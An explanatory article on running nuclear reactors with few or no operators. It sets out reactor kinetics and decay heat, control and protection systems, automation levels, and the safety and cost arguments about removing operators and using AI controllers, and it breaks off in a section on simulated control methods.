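# AI in Reactor Operation: Running Nuclear Reactors with Few or No Human Operators

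## How a reactor is run and what removing its operators means

A nuclear power plant splits atoms to make heat, which produces steam that turns a turbine. People called operators run the process from a control room. Each holds a licence to operate the reactor's controls, and a large plant keeps several on shift around the clock. The company that holds the plant's own licence is called the licensee.

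Developers of small reactors want to run them with far fewer operators, or with none on site, mainly to save money. Interest is strongest in microreactors, which produce up to about 20 megawatts (MW) of electricity and could be built in a factory and shipped. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes plans to run many reactors across a region from a single control centre and to use artificial intelligence (AI) to cut staffing.

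Two separate claims lie behind plans to run reactors with few or no operators. One is that a small reactor's physics makes operator action unnecessary for safety, and the other is that AI can do the operator's job. The first can be true of a plant that uses no AI, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. Telling them apart requires a little reactor physics and some knowledge of what operators do.

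### The chain reaction

A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron usually splits, a process called fission. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, this happens about four times in five (Bays, Abou Jaoude and Borlodan, 2019, *Reactor Fundamentals Handbook*). The two fragments carry about four-fifths of the energy released and heat the fuel as they come to rest in it. Each fission also frees two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei.

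A reactor's power rises or falls depending on k, the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. When k = 1, the reactor is critical and its power holds steady. Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far the reactor is from critical, and positive reactivity means power is rising. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in lowers reactivity and pulling them out raises it. Some reactors also adjust reactivity by dissolving boric acid in the cooling water or varying the water's flow.

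A generation of neutrons in a water-cooled reactor lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second. If every neutron came straight from fission, a reactivity of only 0.001 would multiply power some 22,000 times in one second, and neither a person nor a motor-driven rod could keep up. But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed, because they come from fission fragments, called precursors, that take seconds to minutes to decay. An operating reactor needs these delayed neutrons to sustain its chain reaction, so their delay determines how quickly its power changes.

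Groh (2004), in *Nuclear Physics & Reactor Theory*, a training text that deals mainly with Canada's heavy-water CANDU reactors, gives a simple formula for what follows a sudden small increase in reactivity:

P(t) = P₀ × β/(β − ρ) × e^(t/T), with T = (β − ρ)/(λρ)

P₀ is the starting power, β is the delayed-neutron fraction and λ is the rate at which precursors decay. T is the reactor period, the time power takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). This example uses β = 0.0065, λ = 0.08 per second and a step in reactivity of 0.001.

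Before the step, prompt neutrons (the ones that fission releases at once) fall short of sustaining the reaction by 0.0065, and delayed neutrons fill the gap. The step shrinks the gap to 0.0055. Delayed neutrons at first keep arriving at the old rate, which can now sustain a neutron population 0.0065/0.0055, or about 1.18, times as large. Power therefore jumps by about 18 per cent within a few tenths of a second. Then the larger population produces more precursors, the supply of delayed neutrons grows, and power climbs with a period of 0.0055/(0.08 × 0.001), or about 69 seconds, which means it doubles about every 48 seconds. A person at a panel or a fairly simple electronic circuit can follow a change of that speed.

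By the same formula, a larger step of about 0.0036 is enough to give a period of 10 seconds, the point at which Groh says a reactor should shut itself down. When ρ reaches β, the reactor is critical on prompt neutrons alone, delayed neutrons no longer limit how fast the power changes, and the formula no longer applies. Groh notes that effective control is lost well before then.

The formula also leaves out temperature, which helps stabilise power in most power reactors. Hotter fuel captures more neutrons before they can cause fission, and hotter water is less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they split uranium easily. A rise in power therefore reduces reactivity, and after a step of 0.001 in a hot reactor, power levels off somewhat higher instead of rising indefinitely. Fuel temperature acts almost at once, but coolant temperature can take seconds, minutes or hours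 to have an effect because the water has to travel round its circuit. Not all such effects are stabilising. In a CANDU reactor, steam bubbles in the coolant raise reactivity, though designers keep the increase small enough for the shutdown systems to handle.

### Heat after shutdown

A scram is the rapid insertion of the control rods to stop the chain reaction. Fission power drops steeply, then declines at the rate set by the slowest-decaying delayed-neutron precursors, which have a half-life of 55.6 seconds. But the radioactive products already in the fuel keep releasing heat, which the rods cannot affect. This decay heat starts at 6 to 7 per cent of full power in Groh's account and falls to about 3 per cent in three minutes. Without enough cooling it can melt the fuel, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*.

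A rough formula, which engineers credit to Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, gives its later course:

P(t)/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + t₀)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the number of seconds since shutdown and t₀ the number of seconds the reactor ran beforehand. For a reactor that has run at full power for a year, the answer one hour after shutdown is 0.0622 × (0.194 − 0.032), or about 1 per cent. After a day it is about 0.4 per cent. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* puts formulas of this family within a factor of two of measured values, usually on the high side. (Its authors also looked for the formula in the two papers that a standard handbook cites for it, and apparently found it in neither.)

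Decay heat is the same percentage of a reactor's power at every size, so smaller reactors produce less of it. For a plant that makes 3,000 MW of heat, one per cent is 30 MW, which "requires a lot of cooling" (Touran, 2011). For a 10 MW reactor, it is 0.1 MW, about the output of fifty electric kettles. Large plants need pumps, power and water to remove their decay heat, and people to make sure all three stay available. A very small reactor may lose its heat through the vessel wall to the surrounding air or ground. This is most of what developers mean when they call a microreactor safe without operators.

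The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. Its staff paper *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021) ranks four ways to keep a plant safe. Inherent characteristics come first. These are properties, such as negative temperature feedback, that limit a hazard through the choice of materials and design. Passive safety is second, meaning cooling or shutdown that relies on effects such as gravity, expansion and natural circulation, with no pump, power or command. Automated systems that need power are third, and operator actions are last. A developer's safety case is the structured argument and evidence that a plant is safe enough to operate. The more it relies on lower-ranked measures, the more closely the staff expect to examine the human side of the design. US rules now use the term "self-reliant-mitigation facility"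 for a plant that never needs operator action to limit an accident.

Passive cooling can still fail. NRC researchers, in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), give the example of a cooling circuit that should flow by natural circulation but cannot because someone left a bypass valve closed after maintenance. Passive cooling is more dependable in smaller reactors. Sandia National Laboratories, whose work the researchers quote, says it may be fully dependable where power is so low that the atmosphere can always absorb the residual heat.

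### Control and protection

A reactor has a control system and a separate protection system, and proposals for AI differ greatly depending on which one the AI would be part of. The control system adjusts rods, pumps and valves during normal running to keep power, temperature and pressure where the operators want them. The protection system monitors a few measured values and scrams the reactor (shuts it down rapidly) when one crosses a safety limit, whatever the control system is doing. In large water-cooled plants, related circuits also start emergency cooling water and seal the containment building.

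The two systems differ more in their sensors, logic and purpose than in the hardware they act on, since both may drive the same rods. CANDU designers go further and fit two independent fast shutdown systems that work in different ways. This is meant to guard against common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

CANDU designers also limit the damage that the control system can do. They use small motors to limit how fast the rods can withdraw. The water-filled compartments that trim the reactor's power have narrow tubing, which limits any addition of reactivity to about 0.00015 per second, even if a pipe shears off. At that rate, the step in the worked example would take nearly seven seconds.

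If an AI controller in the control system makes a mistake, the protection system still scrams the reactor when it crosses a limit, and the motors and pipes slow the effects until then. An AI controller inside the protection system would have no such backstop unless designers added one. A scram also stops the plant from producing anything, so a controller that causes scrams can be harmless to the public but useless to the licensee.

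### What a crew does in a shift

At a large US plant, as Boring (2023), in *Human Factors for Advanced Reactors*, describes it, several licensed operators work together in the main control room under a shift supervisor, with field workers elsewhere on the site to support them. Federal rules set a minimum of two senior operators and two operators per shift for a single running reactor. Much of the shift is quiet. The work falls roughly into these kinds:

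- **Start-up.** The crew withdraws rods in steps until the reactor is critical, watching the period all the while, and then raises power and brings the turbine on line.
- **Power changes.** A grid controller may ask for more or less output, and the operators decide whether the plant can safely give it. They have to think ahead, because fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135, a strong absorber of neutrons. Xenon goes on building up for hours after a shutdown and can prevent a restart until it has decayed.
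- **Tests.** Pumps, valves and generators that stand idle until an emergency need regular trials to show that they still work.
- **Alarm diagnosis.** An alarm may mean a leak, a failed pump or only a faulty sensor, and the crew has to work out which.
- **Emergency procedures.** After a scram the operators confirm that the automatic equipment did what it should, then work through written steps to keep the fuel cool.
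- **Decisions the procedures do not cover.** Two instruments disagree, or two small faults combine in a way nobody wrote a page for. Someone has to choose whether to send a worker to look, call for advice or shut down.

Large plants already automate part of reactor operation. Circuits hold pressure, water level and often power near their set values, and they handle the first seconds of an emergency, when a person would be too slow. Much of the rest is still manual or only partly automated. *Automating execution of surveillance procedures for NPP main control rooms* (2024) reports that control has been automated much more slowly over 30 years in the nuclear industry than in other industries, including aviation. Newer plants automate more, and the operator's job changes before it disappears. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026)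 describe operators of advanced reactors who perform few manual actions in routine running and spend their time monitoring, diagnosing and managing exceptions.

*A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) uses a standard division of the operator's work into four tasks: detecting a change, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. Existing automation is strongest at detecting changes and carrying out responses. Most of what AI developers hope to add is in assessment and planning.

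### Automatic, autonomous, remote, unattended

Proposals for removing operators often use four terms that have different meanings. *Automatic control* means that a machine carries out a fixed task, such as holding power at a set value, within limits people have chosen. In *autonomous operation*, a machine also diagnoses conditions, chooses among actions and copes with faults without waiting for a person. *Licensing Challenges Associated with Autonomous Control* (Belles and Muhlheim, 2018) makes a similar distinction between responding to fixed setpoints and acting independently on many inputs and trends. Its list of what a fully autonomous system must handle covers nearly all of the crew's job, including start-up, load changes, alarms, emergencies, decay-heat removal and maintenance planning, all while equipment wears and fails. According to the paper, no operating nuclear power plant had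 a high level of autonomous control in 2018.

In *remote operation*, people supervise or command the reactor from another site. It has its own levels, and *Proposed Operation Levels for Remotely Operated Nuclear Reactors* (2025) offers a hierarchy of them. Remote operation differs from letting a grid controller set the plant's output directly, because the grid controller holds no reactor licence and is adjusting electricity, though reactor power changes as a result. *Unattended operation* means the reactor runs with no operator on site, whether or not anyone watches from elsewhere.

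Moving operators off site and automating a reactor are separate changes. A remote crew could move every rod manually over a data link with hardly any automation, and an autonomous controller could run a reactor even with four operators sitting in front of it.

None of the four words implies AI. When AI is used, it is often as a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation instead of from rules written by engineers. Reinforcement learning is one way to train it, by trial and error against a numerical reward. In model predictive control, the controller repeatedly uses a model of the plant, either learned or based on ordinary physics, to predict which action will work best over the next interval. Either kind of controller may use a digital twin, a computer model of the plant that is continually updated with sensor data. People in the industry disagree about whether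 autonomy requires AI. *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) reports early answers from a survey of stakeholders, no more than 34 per cent of whom thought AI necessary for autonomous control.

For the degree of automation, the usual US reference is a five-level scale in the NRC's design-review guidelines.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Nothing | Perform every task |
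| 2. Shared operation | Performs some tasks | Perform the others by hand |
| 3. Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to | Watch closely, approve actions, step in if they wish |
| 4. Operation by exception | Runs by itself except in specified situations | Approve critical decisions, step in if they wish |
| 5. Autonomous operation | Runs entirely by itself | Monitor, and act as backup where necessary, feasible and permitted |

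Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when nobody responds. Choi and Kim describe this difference for software that executes operating procedures. Under consent, the software waits until the operator presses a button. Under exception, it announces the next action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it within a set time.

A single level rarely describes a whole plant. The same reactor may start up at level 2 and scram at level 5, and Choi and Kim argue for less automation in emergency procedures than in routine ones, so that the operator keeps authority when the stakes are high. The scale also measures how much authority a system has, not how intelligent it is. The NRC's full wording for level 5 describes a system that people cannot normally disable but may start by hand. An ordinary scram circuit, which only compares a reading with a limit, meets that description.

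*Achieving a Level of Autonomy for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors* (Agarwal, 2023) argues that the NRC's levels hold back designs for remote places, and proposes six levels closer to those of the car industry. Choi and Kim place a tipping point between levels 3 and 4 of the six-level scale, where responsibility for handling a failure of the automation passes from a person to the machine.

### A reactor that runs unattended without AI

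The Royal Military College of Canada has a small research reactor called SLOWPOKE-2, which sits in a pool of ordinary water and produces about 20 kilowatts of heat. Its Canadian licence allows unattended operation in automatic mode. The reactor originally had an analogue control system, which the college later replaced with a digital one that has more functions and a better display. Neither is a learned controller. The reactor can run unattended because the hazard is small. An hour after shutdown, even following a long run at full power, the decay heat would be about 200 watts.

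If the licensee of a 3,000 MW plant installed every AI product on the market, software would predict which pump will fail, sort the alarms, diagnose faults and recommend the next step in each procedure. An operator would read the recommendation and turn the switch, so the plant would be barely past level 2 on the NRC's scale. It would still have its full crew, and 30 MW of decay heat to remove an hour after a scram.

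NuScale, an American design in which a plant can have up to twelve small reactors, falls between the two. The NRC has approved three operators to run all twelve from one control room. Choi and Kim link that staffing to digital controls and to a safety case in which the reactors stay cool without action by an operator or a computer. The design greatly reduced the number of operators per reactor without having AI take over their work.

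SLOWPOKE-2 is a limited precedent for autonomous power reactors. It has no turbine or customers, generates no electricity, and produces a five-hundredth of the heat of a 10 MW microreactor. The NRC staff settled on it in 2021 because they had asked the US Department of Energy and foreign regulators for an autonomous power reactor to study and found none.

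## The arguments for and against removing operators

Kaufman's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era* reported that no commercial microreactor was running anywhere in the world in spring 2026, so the debate over removing operators draws on design documents, other industries and general principles about people and machines. Supporters cite reactor physics, the speed and stamina of machines, and cost. Opponents reply that designers never foresee everything, that automation weakens the skills of the people who remain, and that a plant needs more than one kind of safeguard. Some opponents also doubt the supporters' claims about reactor physics.

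### Physics in place of people

Developers mainly argue that a plant with a small enough core is at least as safe with nobody there. They assume that such a core stays cool after any credible accident without anyone acting, and that an operator who is not needed for safety can only add cost and chances for error.

Westinghouse's eVinci, a 5 MW microreactor, is a typical case. According to Westinghouse's *eVinci Microreactor* page, heat passes from the core to a surrounding canister and then to the air without operator action. Nuclear Engineering International describes the design as "walk-away safe". The core loses reactivity as it heats up, and if the power fails, gravity or springs turn the control drums at the core's edge to their "off" positions.

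Some designs would also adjust their own power to match demand. The leader of a microreactor project at Los Alamos National Laboratory explained how in an interview for *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020), a Sandia report for the NRC. When the generator draws more heat, the core cools and contracts slightly, fewer neutrons escape, and power rises to match. A person would only need to turn a dial to set the output.

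Caroline DeWitte, co-founder of the reactor developer Oklo, makes the strongest version of the claim. The NRC rejected Oklo's application in 2022, and DeWitte told Kaufman that the regulator had insisted on assuming that passive features could fail. "Literally, the physics of the metal made it safe," DeWitte said, and asked whether it was reasonable to assume that metal is no longer metal.

Fleming and colleagues treat only inherent safety as absolutely reliable, because passive safety depends on conditions around the reactor staying within certain bounds. Metal always expands when heated, so the resulting loss of reactivity is hard to prevent. Passive removal of decay heat is less dependable. Small pressure differences drive the natural circulation, and a slight loss of heat transfer at the far end of the circuit can stop the flow. An earthquake might cause such a loss by knocking the cooling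 fins off a heat exchanger.

How much this matters depends on how quickly cooling would deteriorate. Fleming and colleagues sort the possibilities into four bands and take rough times from guidance the US industry wrote after the Fukushima accident.

| What happens to cooling | When someone must act | Where people need to be |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions never change in practice, as when the open air can absorb all the heat | Generally never | Anywhere |
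| It worsens very slowly | After about 24 hours or more | Off site, with equipment they can bring |
| It worsens somewhat slowly | Within several hours | On site, with equipment already there; extra staff start arriving by about six hours |
| It worsens fast | Soon after the event | On site, trained and ready |

A claim that a reactor needs no operator action often comes with a time limit. Among designs larger than microreactors, Babcock & Wilcox intended its mPower to need no operator for at least 72 hours after a design-basis accident (one that designers must plan for). Westinghouse's own small modular reactor could go seven days before it needed more water. Limits like these can justify an empty control room if help arrives in time. Developers most want to run reactors unattended at remote sites, but Fleming and colleagues warn that reaching such a site may take considerably longer than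 24 hours.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, questions whether developers have proved their claims. In a report for the group (2021), he listed passive shutdown and cooling among the advantages that developers advertise, and asked how to tell genuine innovations from unattainable ones. At a talk on the NRC's planned rules for new reactors, which the news site Common Dreams (2022) covered, Lyman warned that the rules would put first-of-a-kind reactors in densely populated areas with no evacuation planning, security forces or highly trained operators.

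In November 2026 the NRC approved construction of four gas-cooled reactors beside a chemical plant in Texas. Lyman (2026), in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, called the decision "reckless". Nobody has built the design in the United States, and it has no conventional containment building. The dispute is not about operators, but the objection also applies to removing them, because developers use much the same claim, that the core cannot release much radioactivity, to justify leaving out containment, evacuation zones and licensed operators. If the claim is wrong for some design, all of those safeguards are missing at once.

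Supporters answer that a plant must qualify for these exemptions. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* analyses a rule that the NRC proposed in April 2026 for low-hazard reactors. An applicant would have to show that the worst accident considered would give a person outside the site no more than 1 rem, about the dose from a CT scan. The institute argues that staffing such a plant like a large one may add no meaningful protection. It broadly favours the rule but attaches a condition that Lyman might accept. The safety case must be "durable", and the NRC should explain how a licensee will show throughout the plant's life that operator action is still unnecessary.

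Calculations alone are unlikely to settle the matter. Better evidence would come from full-scale tests in which engineers turn off the pumps at power, block part of the air path or remove some of the fins, and repeat the tests after years of dust and corrosion. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, criticised the US Department of Energy for secretly rewriting the safety rules under which it authorises some of the first experimental reactors and cutting hundreds of pages of detailed requirements.

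### Does a spare safeguard help?

Even if the physics is as good as developers believe, an operator might still make a reactor safer. Nuclear engineers follow the principle of defence in depth, which requires several independent layers of protection so that no single failure or mistaken assumption releases radioactive material. The layers usually run from conservative design, through control and protection systems, to accident management and off-site emergency plans. People work in most of these layers and fail in different ways from valves and software. The argument is that, since every safety calculation is uncertain, a licensee should not give up this different kind of protection merely because the calculation shows no need for it.

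This argument depends on how often the automatic safeguard and the operator fail for the same reason, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands, and the operator then fails to rescue the plant one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, both happen together once in 10,000 demands. But suppose one in ten of the safeguard's failures comes from a false sensor reading that also misleads the operator. Both then fail in 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.00019 of demands, or about once in 5,300. The operator still reduces the rate of unrescued failures about fivefold, rather than tenfold.

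But an operator can also defeat a safeguard that is working, perhaps by turning off cooling that looks unnecessary. In this example, the operator's whole benefit disappears if that happens more than about once in 1,200 demands. If the automatic safeguard fails only once in a million demands, the limit falls to about once in 1.2 million. The case for letting operators override a safeguard therefore weakens as the safeguard becomes more reliable. A designer can avoid much of this trade-off by letting operators start extra cooling but not stop passive cooling. Records of how often crews have rescued plants, and how often they have made things worse, would show whether operators help on balance in practice.

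A second layer of defence does not have to be human. CANDU reactors, for example, have two automatic shutdown systems. But the NRC staff whom Fleming and colleagues interviewed worried less about a reactor that shuts itself down through physical processes than about one whose pumps and valves depend on complex computer logic with no "human backstop". Defence in depth is therefore a stronger argument for keeping people at a plant that relies on software for its safety than at one that would cool itself even with every computer off.

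Removing operators would still leave mistakes by designers and maintenance workers. Andreas Bye manages a long-running research project at Halden in Norway on how people and technology work together in control rooms. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) discusses latent failures, which are faults that these workers introduce and nobody notices until something else goes wrong. Many analysts wonder whether latent failures will become a larger share of the risk, and Bye suggests that using AI to design plants may be one reason. At present, operators often have to cope with these failures.

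### Machines that do not get tired

The argument for machines as supervisors starts from the limits of human attention. Much of it appears in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper that critics of automation like to cite. Its author, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noted that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch an instrument on which little happens for more than about half an hour. A computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person, to more measurements and by more exact criteria. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted reliable automatic protection whatever it cost. She argued that engineers should not build a plant if they could not provide this protection and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

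An interviewee from the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, told Fleming and colleagues that human monitoring is redundant. The interviewee said operators are already "remote" because shielding separates them from the reactor. They mostly rely on instruments, which a computer can read too.

This argument depends first on the instruments. In presentations on eVinci, Westinghouse (2020, 2021) listed the core's high temperature, the number of signal connections and the reactor's novelty as challenges for its sensors. A person on site can at least hear a bad bearing that no sensor monitors.

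Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge pointed out. If a pipe leaks slowly, for example, a level controller adds water to keep the level steady, and nothing looks wrong until the make-up pump reaches its limit. By then the leak may be large. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes in readings as well as crossed limits, and that they fail obviously. A fair test of a machine supervisor would use faults its builders did not choose, and would measure how many it caught, how early it caught them, and how many false alarms it raised.

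Automating a task does not require AI if people can fully specify its rules. Lauren Fortier, a doctoral student at MIT who supervised reactor operations on a US aircraft carrier, is building a supervisory controller from finite-state automata. These are explicit rules that set the action and the next state for each event in each plant state. *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* (Apte, 2026) quotes Fortier's reason for avoiding machine learning: "we do not yet have the tools to validate the operation of such systems". The argument from speed and stamina therefore supports conventional automation first. Learned controllers become attractive for judgements that nobody can write down as rules, but Bainbridge's condition for trusting the computer does not hold for those judgements.

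### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and they must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails. This work requires more skill than their old job did but gives them less practice.

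One of the losses Bainbridge describes is manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. Skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who spends long enough monitoring becomes a beginner again. By the time the automation hands over control, something has usually gone wrong, and the plant may need an unusually skilled operator.

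Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they forget classroom teaching that they never put into practice. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. At manual plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who has to take over in a hurry does not have that time.

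Monitoring has a further problem. Managers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people, then ask a person to check those decisions. The person cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. (Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched it to manual.)

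Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or by practicing on a simulator if that was impossible. Operators of a reactor that follows demand by itself may have hardly anything to do by hand, so they would have to rely on the simulator. A simulator can teach general strategies, but it cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

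People often cite Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" as a reason to keep operators, but its criticism is mainly of plants that automate most of the job and keep a person as backup. Supporters of removing operators can accept the whole argument and conclude that the backup should go too. Bainbridge allowed for this where shutdown is simple and cheap, since the straightforward answer is then to shut down automatically. Problems arise when a process cannot simply stop, as with an aircraft in flight, and a person or an automatic system must stabilise it.

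A microreactor with reliable passive cooling may meet that condition for public safety. How disruptive a shutdown is depends on the customer. A data centre with a grid connection can switch to grid power, but an Arctic village that relies on one reactor for heat in January cannot wait several days for a technician. Trials in which people take over a failing plant after long periods of monitoring can measure the loss of skill. Judging whether removing operators entirely avoids the problem also requires knowing how often such reactors shut themselves down and for how long.

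### Events that nobody planned for

Bye argues most directly for keeping people, on the grounds that some design assumptions will always turn out to be false and "black swans will keep popping up". People can reason about the situation in front of them, while automation acts on what its designers expected. Bye concludes that safety-related operations will always need a human role around the clock, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes as an example of what can happen when faith in technology leads to people being overlooked. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of Bainbridge, similarly treats the variability of human behaviour, which designers often try to suppress, as an indispensable asset.

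Few people in the industry would dispute that designers miss things, and a count of events at operating plants that fell outside the safety analysis would show how often. The claim that machines cannot go beyond their designers' expectations is weaker than it was in 1983, because today's AI agents do improvise. It is unclear how dependably they would do so in a damaged reactor. Bye remarks that 94 per cent accuracy may be good enough in some fields, but reactor control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

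Operators' ability to improvise also has limits. Bainbridge found that people are impressive problem solvers when they have time, but less effective when they do not. Training can hinder improvisation too. Bainbridge considered it ironic that plants rely on operators to fill the gaps in written procedures when much of their training consists of following instructions.

How well people can handle an unforeseen event depends more on how much time they have than on whether they sit in the control room. When a reactor stays cool for days, they can think carefully and bring in specialists from anywhere. Someone must already be on site if a plant deteriorates within minutes, and that person will be working under the worst conditions for clear thought. Unforeseen events are therefore a good reason to have capable people available to every reactor, but a weaker reason to station them at one that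 deteriorates slowly. Relying on people off site, however, assumes that the sensors and data link survive the event.

Bye would make exceptions based on the worst possible consequences. It might be acceptable for AI to run a reactor on the Moon, or one buried in a remote place, without human oversight. For ordinary industrial plants, Bye expects that regulators will probably keep requiring some human oversight.

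### What one post costs

In a 2020 presentation on eVinci, Westinghouse described fully autonomous operation with few or no operators on site and said this would significantly reduce operating costs and strengthen the business case.

Filling one post around the clock takes about five people. A week has 168 hours, which is a little over four 40-hour working weeks, and covering leave, training and sickness brings the number to about five. If each person costs $200,000 a year with benefits and overheads, the post costs $1 million. A 5 MW plant that runs 90 per cent of the time produces 5 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 39,420 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, so the post adds about $25 per MWh. A 1,000 MW plant produces about 7.9 million MWh, so the same post adds about $0.13 per MWh.

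Staffing a small plant with the same four licensed posts as a large one would add about $100 per MWh to the cost of its electricity. NRC staff told Fleming and colleagues that the standard staffing requirements would be prohibitive given a microreactor's low output.

At an assumed price of $100 per MWh, an operator post at the 1,000 MW plant pays for its salary by preventing ten hours of lost output a year. At the 5 MW plant, it would have to prevent 2,000 hours, or 83 days.

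These figures are a strong argument against giving every microreactor its own operators, but a much weaker argument for removing operators entirely. If one remote post supervises ten 5 MW plants, it adds about $2.50 per MWh to the cost of each plant's electricity, so sharing achieves nine-tenths of the saving. Removing the shared post would save only the remaining $2.50 per MWh, and would lose whatever the supervisor contributes to safety.

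Other costs may also offset some of the saving. A site may still need maintenance workers and guards, and the remote centre, data links and call-outs all cost money. Bainbridge observed that automating some modes of operation costs more than the product justifies. Start-up could be one of these at a reactor that seldom stops. The saving also matters more in some markets than in others. *Prospects for Nuclear Microreactors* (2022) identifies possible uses in "unique and localized applications" if the reactors can compete on cost. An extra $25 per MWh may be tolerable at a mine that trucks in diesel but ruinous on an ordinary grid. Full accounts from the first commercial plants, including outages, would replace these estimates of what keeping operators costs, but would not show that a plant is safe without them.

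### Keeping a person in order to move faster

Some people in the industry take a position between removing operators and leaving their job as it is. They want to keep a person in the loop because they think it will bring AI into service sooner. The programme for the *Me, Myself, and AI* session at the NRC's annual conference in March 2026 listed a talk by Bye subtitled "How Human-in-the-Loop Enables Faster Deployment".

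Bye's paper shows how this could work. Nuclear plants will not face looser safety requirements just because the technology is new, but developers can choose how much of the safety case depends on the AI. If they restrict its inputs and outputs, keep the protection system conventional and have a person approve important actions, the safety claim can depend on equipment and people that regulators already know how to assess. The AI then has to be useful but not nearly perfect. Comparing licensing times for similar proposals with and without a person in the loop would test the prediction.

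Fortier's work at MIT takes a similar approach. The automation first guides operators through steps they would have taken anyway, then gradually gains autonomy. Fortier finds that starting with familiar steps reassures operators and builds trust.

Westinghouse is a less clear example. The eVinci team's chief engineer spoke in the same NRC session as Bye, but the company's published aim is to take operators off the site. After the NRC approved the first reports on eVinci's control system, Westinghouse called autonomous operation a "future goal" and said the system minimises operator input. That suggests a staged approach, with people involved at first, but Westinghouse did not claim there that keeping them would speed up deployment.

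Bainbridge's criticism applies most to this compromise. A regulator who gives credit for human approval assumes that the person can tell a bad recommendation from a good one, perhaps after months of only good ones. Bye recognises the problem, and asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight" and whether people who have only ever monitored will be able to step in. One remedy Bye offers, as a "wild idea", is to have a language model randomly mix bad advice with good so that operators stay alert. Bainbridge considered a similar idea in 1983, artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep its supervisor alert, but rejected it because operators would stop trusting the system.

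## Simulation studies of AI control

Most of the evidence that AI can control a reactor comes from simulators, which are computer models of a plant. A learned controller makes thousands of mistakes during training, and no licensee would allow them on a real reactor. Researchers can also use a simulator to test different controllers on the same power change and compare the results.

The usual test is load following, in which a controller moves the control rods so that power tracks a changing target. Conventional automatic controllers already do this, so a learned controller that succeeds at it has not taken over any of the operator's judgement. The useful comparison is therefore with the best conventional controller for the same job.

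### Three ways to choose a rod movement

The standard industrial method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Suppose the target rises from 70 to 80 per cent of full power, and ten seconds later power has climbed steadily to 75. The error, e, is now 5 percentage points. The controller adds three terms to get a rod position, u, measured from a reference point:

u = K_p × e + K_i × ∫e dt + K_d × de/dt

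The three K values are gains, which engineers choose when they tune the controller. This example uses invented gains of 2, 0.04 and 10. The proportional term responds to the present error and gives 2 × 5 = 10 mm. The integral term responds to the error accumulated so far, 75 point-seconds, and gives 0.04 × 75 = 3 mm. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. The error is shrinking by half a point per second, so this term gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5 mm, which slows the approach. The controller's output is the sum, 8 mm, and it recalculates a fraction of a second later.

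The integral term removes small errors that would otherwise persist, such as the one xenon causes as it builds up in the fuel. A PID controller needs no model of the reactor, but gains suited to one power level may be too weak or too strong at another. Some controllers therefore switch between several sets of gains, which engineers call gain scheduling.

Model predictive control looks ahead. The controller tries out possible sequences of rod movements on a model of the reactor and gives each sequence a score, for example:

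J = Σ [q × (P_k − P*_k)² + r × u_k²]

P_k is the predicted power at step k, P*_k is the target and u_k is the rod movement. The weights q and r set how heavily the score penalises tracking errors relative to rod movement. The controller picks the sequence with the lowest score among those that break no limit, such as a maximum temperature. It makes only the first movement in the sequence, then reads the instruments again and repeats the process. In the example above, it might reject a 12 mm withdrawal because the model predicts an overshoot to 84 per cent. A PID controller would react to the overshoot only as it developed. If the model is wrong, however, the controller's choices will be wrong too.

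A predictive controller can use an ordinary physics model. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for engineering work, includes a simulated 100-kilowatt microreactor with rotating drums around the core, each of which absorbs neutrons on one side. Detailed simulations give the reactivity at various drum angles. A smooth curve fitted to those results gives the reactivity for a simple set of equations for power and delayed neutrons, which can be solved fast enough for predictive control. AI agents may help to build such a controller, but the controller has no learned components.

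Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error on a simulator before it goes into use as a controller. The trained network turns instrument readings directly into an action, without searching through alternatives.

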